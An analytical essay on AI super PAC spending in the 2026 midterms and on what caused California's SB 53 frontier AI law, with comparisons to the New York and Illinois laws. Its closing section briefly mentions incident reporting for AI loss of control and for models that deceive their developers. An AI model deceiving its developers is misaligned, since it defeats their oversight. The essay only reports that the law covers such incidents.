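Estimates of the money spent on Bores range from $21.3 million to $27 million. The lower figure, from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), covers only the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes other super PACs that favour safety rules. For South Carolina, White reported nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, Newsweek $4.5 million, and Stan $4.8 million a day later. Late filings and differences over which groups count as AI money may each explain part of that gap. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer tracks a list of super PACs and other committees that its staff chose for their ties to the industry.

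These trackers also miss some spending because they rely on federal filings. For example, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future funded a group supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, which is a state race. Nonprofits can also pay for advertisements about AI that don't ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate. The $79 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what AI super PACs spent on federal candidates, but too low as an estimate of all spending meant to influence AI politics.

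### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races that Fairshake's candidates were always likely to win from the others:

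| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both together | 92 | 84 | 91% |

If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its win rate would still have been 80 percent. It could have reached 95 percent, without winning any more competitive races, by giving a little money to another 68 sure winners. Its record looks very different when measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. Its largest loss was in Ohio, where $64 million of crypto money failed to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

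The same problem affects AI money. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so a high win rate there would be almost no evidence of its influence. Its opponent Public First also backed some favourites, so its win rate can mislead in the same way. A win rate would count New York's 12th District as one win for Leading the Future and one loss for Public First, although the race drew more than a quarter of all the AI money and elected someone who agrees with Public First on the main issue.

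Spending on safe seats may still be worthwhile if the aim is access, because a member of Congress who was certain to win may take a supporter's call anyway. In a 2016 field experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the offices learned that the people coming were donors. Those donors had given to campaigns, which super PACs can't do, but the result suggests that a network might also gain access to candidates who never needed its help.

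### What campaign money changes

Winners usually spend more than losers, but that is partly because donors prefer to back likely winners. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same candidates faced each other more than once, which helped separate the effect of spending from that of the candidates' appeal. He found that spending had very little effect on the vote.

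Kalla and Broockman reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from 49 field experiments, most of which tested visits, calls and post. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Contact can have more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters decide. Television may also have more effect than leaflets. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in 2022 that its effects were larger in lower-profile races than in presidential elections.

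On this evidence, AI money is most likely to change the result of a primary between little-known candidates. Bores's primary fits that description fairly well, yet the side that spent more on him lost. One race can't prove that the money had no effect, since Bores might have done worse without it. In South Carolina, the $4.8 million in spending had to overcome both party loyalty and a national swing.

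No comparable study seems to have measured whether super PACs frighten politicians who are not their targets. Researchers could check whether state legislators who planned to run for Congress became less likely to sponsor AI bills after Leading the Future attacked Bores. The 2026 results gave these legislators some reassurance, since Wiener won, as did Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who attacked AI super PACs while running for the state senate. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But legislators remember threats from groups that still have $20 million, and election results don't show which bills they were too afraid to introduce.

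### Votes on data centres

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. These results slightly overstate how widespread the opposition is, because opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already strong. But Gallup found similar opposition across the country, so the locations of the votes don't fully explain the results.

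Newsweek quotes Democratic consultant Larry Huynh as saying the election was about "costs and corruption". People saw data centre builders receive tax breaks while their own electricity bills rose and some had trouble getting water. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, much more than AI super PACs spent in total.

This gives legislators a mandate to deal with electricity bills, water and tax breaks, but very little mandate to act on catastrophic risk. Congress could satisfy many of these voters with a law like the failed Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop households paying for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Such a law would not restrict which models companies could train. In Newsweek's scores, the parties in Congress differ sharply on data centres but hardly at all on AI safety, so a vote for a Democrat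 was not clearly a vote for stricter safety rules.

The measures could affect catastrophic risk even though no one voted on that issue. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. With fewer new chips, companies might train frontier models more slowly, or they might build in other countries or shift existing chips from serving customers to training. A moratorium adopted because of electricity prices would also lose its justification once prices fell, whether or not AI had become safer.

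Safety advocates would do better to cite polls with direct questions about the risk, such as AP-NORC's question about keeping AI under human control. Those polls still don't show that people will base their vote on the issue. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

### Does Anthropic's money compromise the safety side?

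White argues that Anthropic's political efforts often do more to disadvantage its competitors than to protect the public. White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* describes the fight between the two networks as a tug-of-war between rival companies. Anthropic replies that the rules it wants would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both can be right, because independent testing would burden Anthropic, while export controls on chips would mainly hurt its Chinese rivals.

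Anthropic says that none of its $40 million may be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction limits election spending less than it appears to, because the gift can replace other donations. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that and free those donations for elections. American tax rules also prevent this kind of nonprofit from making elections its main activity, so a larger education budget can increase what it may spend on candidates. Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million to the Public First super PAC did not carry Anthropic's restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

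Public First Action has other donors. It had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, so the company has supplied at most about 40 percent of its money, which is still enough to make the group think carefully before opposing Anthropic. The money can also embarrass the candidates it supports, as it did when Wiener's opponents criticised him for it. Wiener answered that Public First supported him because he had led on AI regulation. Hours after his victory was declared, he called METR's findings about AI speeding up research at Anthropic "very concerning" and said, "We need to slow this down." The support didn't stop him from criticising the company's work, at least after he had won.

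Refusing company money would leave the safety side much poorer. In the summer, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina, but it couldn't have matched the spending against Bores.

Public First can greatly weaken the charge that it works for Anthropic, its largest known donor, by campaigning in the new Congress for a stronger bill than the company has drafted. In July, Anthropic called for governments to be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, but its leaked draft bill offered a much narrower power.

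## Tracing the causes of California's frontier AI law

Congress has not passed a law like the one Anthropic drafted, but California has had a frontier AI law since January 2026. Five parties could claim some credit for it. Safety groups sponsored it, a panel of academics supplied many of its ideas, Anthropic backed it, trade associations got it weakened, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stronger bill.

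### Why credit is hard to assign

Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt explain the general problem in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay in Stanford Social Innovation Review. After any victory in a legislature, many groups claim the credit, but no victory is the work of one group. Like Skocpol, Teles and Schmitt compare President Obama's health reform with the failed cap-and-trade bill, but they think luck may explain most of the difference in outcome. They would judge an advocacy group over many years by how well it adapts to events, rather than by whether it won a particular campaign. Other contributors to the Review replied that evaluators can be more rigorous than this.

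Everyone involved in California's law has a reason to flatter their own role. The sponsoring groups depend on donors who want results, Newsom wants voters to think he balanced safety and growth, and Anthropic benefits from looking responsible. Much of the work was also private. When San Francisco Public Press requested records showing who had influenced the final text, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no communications with the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. Segerie found it hard to judge how much credit his own private memos in France deserved, and the task is harder for outsiders in California because they can't see who wrote to whom.

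### How to test explanations of a single event

Process tracing tests rival explanations of an event against the detailed evidence we would expect if each were true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test, including the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible. A burglary suspect who was abroad that night is ruled out, but being in town proves little. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that hardly any other explanation would predict, such as the stolen watch in the suspect's drawer. Finding the watch nearly proves his guilt, but not finding it weakens the case only a little, since he may have sold it.

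The other two tests are straw-in-the-wind, which slightly raises or lowers the odds of an explanation, and doubly decisive, which confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics. In a note added in 2019, Collier warns that rival explanations can both be true, which matters a good deal in this case.

### From the veto to the signature

Wiener introduced his first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to prepare safety measures before training, including a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that in August Wiener responded to industry advice by removing a planned state agency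 and a penalty for perjury. A smaller Board of Frontier Models remained.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. More than 100 current and former AI company employees urged Newsom to sign it, and Anthropic told him that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI warned that businesses might leave the state and that Nancy Pelosi asked Newsom to veto the bill.

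Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for how people would use them. The same day he announced that three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state design something better.

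Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a modest proposal to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The academics published a draft report in March and a final one on 17 June, recommending transparency about safety practices, reports of serious incidents, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. In early July, Wiener added rules requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An Assembly committee then added independent audits, starting in 2030.

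Most of the weakening of the bill came in the 5 September amendments, a week before the final votes. The table draws on the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before September 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of unreasonably risky models | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
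| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first offence under SB 1047 would have been $100 million. One change made SB 53 stricter by lowering the casualty threshold in its definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage stayed the same.

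The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists eight business groups as opponents, although some said they would accept the bill with further changes. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

The two bills had similar support among legislators. The Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 30 votes to 9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53. SB 53's earlier vote of 37 to 0 was on the version without safety plans. Any account of the law's causes therefore has to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

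### Did insiders make a bill he could sign?

If experts and company insiders brought about this law, it should resemble their advice, they should have had contact with the people writing it, and Newsom should have relied on them when he explained his decision. There is evidence of all three. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, calls the academics' report a "roadmap". Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Anthropic wrote to legislators that the bill would require practices that it and other leading companies already followed, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

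The timing also fits, since Wiener expanded the bill three weeks after the final report. Bayes' rule shows how much this should count. Let H be the claim that the report led him to expand the bill, and E the fact that he did so just afterwards. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ (P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H starts at 50 percent. If the report led him to expand the bill, he had an 80 percent chance of doing it around then, and if it didn't, the chance was 20 percent. The timing raises the probability of H to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent.

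But MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have blocked most state AI laws. Wiener may have been waiting for that vote. If that possibility raises the 20 percent to 50, the probability of H rises only to about 62 percent.

The report explains less of what the law finally contained. The academics wanted independent evaluation and protection for contractors, but the September amendments removed the audits and left contractors out. MultiState found that the draft report's principles were surprisingly close to the bill Newsom had vetoed, so the academics probably contributed authority more than new ideas. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, so opponents couldn't easily dismiss her panel as a front for safety campaigners. Both sides quoted the report, and trade associations used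 its warning against thresholds based on a developer's size to argue against SB 53's revenue threshold.

The record contains no direct evidence that the report changed Newsom's mind, such as a message from his staff saying so. Insider support also wasn't enough to get SB 1047 enacted in 2024, though famous scientists, company staff and Anthropic all backed it to some degree.

### Did outside pressure make doing nothing costly?

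If this account is right, there should be a visible campaign and some sign that Newsom was worried about having no safety law, and both exist. He promised to work with the Legislature in his message vetoing SB 1047, and he admitted that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) announced the veto alongside the new expert group and 17 AI bills he had signed. A governor who thought a veto alone would look bad might well do this, but so might one who simply believed what he wrote, so this is only weak evidence for the account.

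The evidence that polls influenced Newsom is weaker. Polls commissioned by supporters in 2024 found majorities for SB 1047, while one commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. Newsom vetoed the bill despite the favorable polls, and neither his veto message nor his message on signing the later law mentions polls. That omission is only weak evidence against their influence, because politicians rarely admit to following polls. A private memo weighing the political risk of a second veto would be strong evidence that polls mattered, but no such memo is public.

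Wiener's behaviour also suggests that the pressure had limits. He began 2025 with a bill on whistleblower protections and a computing cluster, and waited for the governor's experts to report before asking for more. If the fight over SB 1047 had made a safety law unavoidable, he could have started with a stronger bill.

### Did each side need the other?

If so, the process should have stalled when one side was missing, and each side should have supplied something the other couldn't. In 2024 the campaigners had a strong bill and large majorities, but they got no law because much of the industry opposed them and the governor wasn't persuaded. The fight over that bill helped produce the expert group, whose report gave Wiener an argument for expanding SB 53. Encode and its allies provided a bill and an organised coalition for the report's ideas. Encode AI (2025) presented the July amendments as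 putting the experts' recommendations into law, which was a sensible way to approach a governor who had chosen the experts.

The link between SB 1047 and the academics' report is the weakest in this causal chain. Newsom had already worked with Berkeley and Stanford under a 2023 executive order on AI, so he might have asked the same academics for advice even if nobody had proposed SB 1047. But their task closely matched his complaint in the veto message that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Without SB 1047, a report on catastrophic risk from frontier models would probably have come later, and legislators would have had less reason to act on it.

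California also never tried the inside game alone, so the claim that insiders needed campaigners depends on a guess about what would have happened without SB 1047. The evidence for that claim is therefore weaker than the evidence that campaigners needed insiders.

### Or was the bill simply weak enough?

The least flattering explanation is that Newsom signed SB 53 because it required little of companies and suited his interests. If so, he should have dropped his earlier objections once the costly provisions were gone, and the record comes close to showing that he did. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, and so does SB 53.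 His stated objections therefore can't fully explain why he signed SB 53.

SB 53's lighter demands on AI companies better explain why it became law. When Wiener expanded the bill in July, he described one difference from SB 1047 as "No liability". The Assembly committee's staff described the September amendments as a response to opponents' concerns, and wrote that SB 53 took a "very light-touch approach". According to San Francisco Public Press, Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, before the vote. KQED headlined its report *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

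Newsom also had political reasons to sign something. Many people expected him to run for president, and a moderate safety law let him contrast California with Washington. When the experts' final report came out, the California Governor's Office (2025) contrasted it with President Trump's attempt to override state AI laws. Newsom's signing message presented the law as a blueprint for places beyond California. In the governor's press release, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", so his office clearly helped shape the text. It isn't clear which clauses the office changed, and thanks in a joint press release are weak evidence of a larger role.

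This explanation accounts well for the form SB 53 took but less well for why there was a bill at all, because Newsom could have pleased the industry groups even more by not signing a bill.

The four explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear. The campaign for SB 1047 probably explains why California was considering a frontier law in 2025. The experts made it easier for Wiener to ask for more than whistleblower protection, and for Newsom to agree after vetoing SB 1047. Industry lobbying and Newsom's own limits explain most of the provisions removed in September. None of these explanations should be treated as settled while Wiener's correspondence with companies and the governor's office remains private.

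### SB 1047 as a radical flank

SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate. This resembles a positive radical flank effect, but the usual theory concerns two factions that exist at the same time, and here the same senator made a large request and then a smaller one. By 2025 SB 1047 was dead and no longer a threat to companies, so under the bargaining model they had reason to accept SB 53 only if they thought something worse might follow, such as a tougher bill the next year.

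Supporters of SB 53 compared it with SB 1047, as we would expect if the comparison mattered. Anthropic contrasted the two bills in its letter, and legislative staff repeatedly described SB 53 as narrower. But the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called SB 53's requirements impractical and its definition of catastrophic risk vague. A company could also have favored SB 53 on its merits alone. The comparison probably helped persuade Newsom, who could point to a compromise, more than it helped persuade the trade associations.

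New York posed a more immediate threat. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision while California was finishing SB 53. A company that wanted mild state rules therefore had a reason to help California set the example for other states.

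### New York and Illinois

California's compromise then helped weaken New York's bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future pressed Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. She sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with language almost word for word from California's law. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, resisted, and in December she signed a version that kept some of their stronger provisions. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the maximum penalty for a first violation fell to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

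New York's experience supports the view that bargaining with a governor determines much of what a law contains. New York also passed its frontier law without an earlier veto or an expert panel. But Hochul could borrow California's text, so California may still have needed those steps.

Illinois provides evidence against the idea that only a weak bill can become law. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, two years before the date in the clause that California deleted. Illinois has far fewer AI companies to lose than California, and when SB 315 was signed, developers were already subject to SB 53 and public concern about AI had grown. Audits may have been too much for Newsom in 2025, but they were politically possible in at least one state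 by 2026.

Politicians and lobbyists in each state could learn from the other states, so the three laws aren't independent tests. But they do suggest that a weak first law can help opponents in one state and supporters in another. Industry used SB 53 as an upper limit in New York, while Illinois treated SB 53's requirements more like a minimum.

### What developers have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies, so for them the duty to publish and follow a framework has mainly changed the legal consequences of breaking one. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before the law took effect. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

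The law also requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies had not routinely done this before. The summaries could warn officials about a dangerous model before its release, but they are confidential, so the public can't judge whether they have changed anything.

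Companies can still weaken their frameworks. SB 53 requires them to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days, but it doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. This allowed Anthropic, a month after the law took effect, to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic later decided to delay training a model, which SB 53 doesn't require.

The September amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July covered any loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage. The final law covers property damage only if it is catastrophic. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it may have fallen outside that category, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers.

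The Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature its first anonymised summary of reported incidents by January 2027. Even a long list would not show whether companies had become more careful or had only begun to report incidents they previously kept private.
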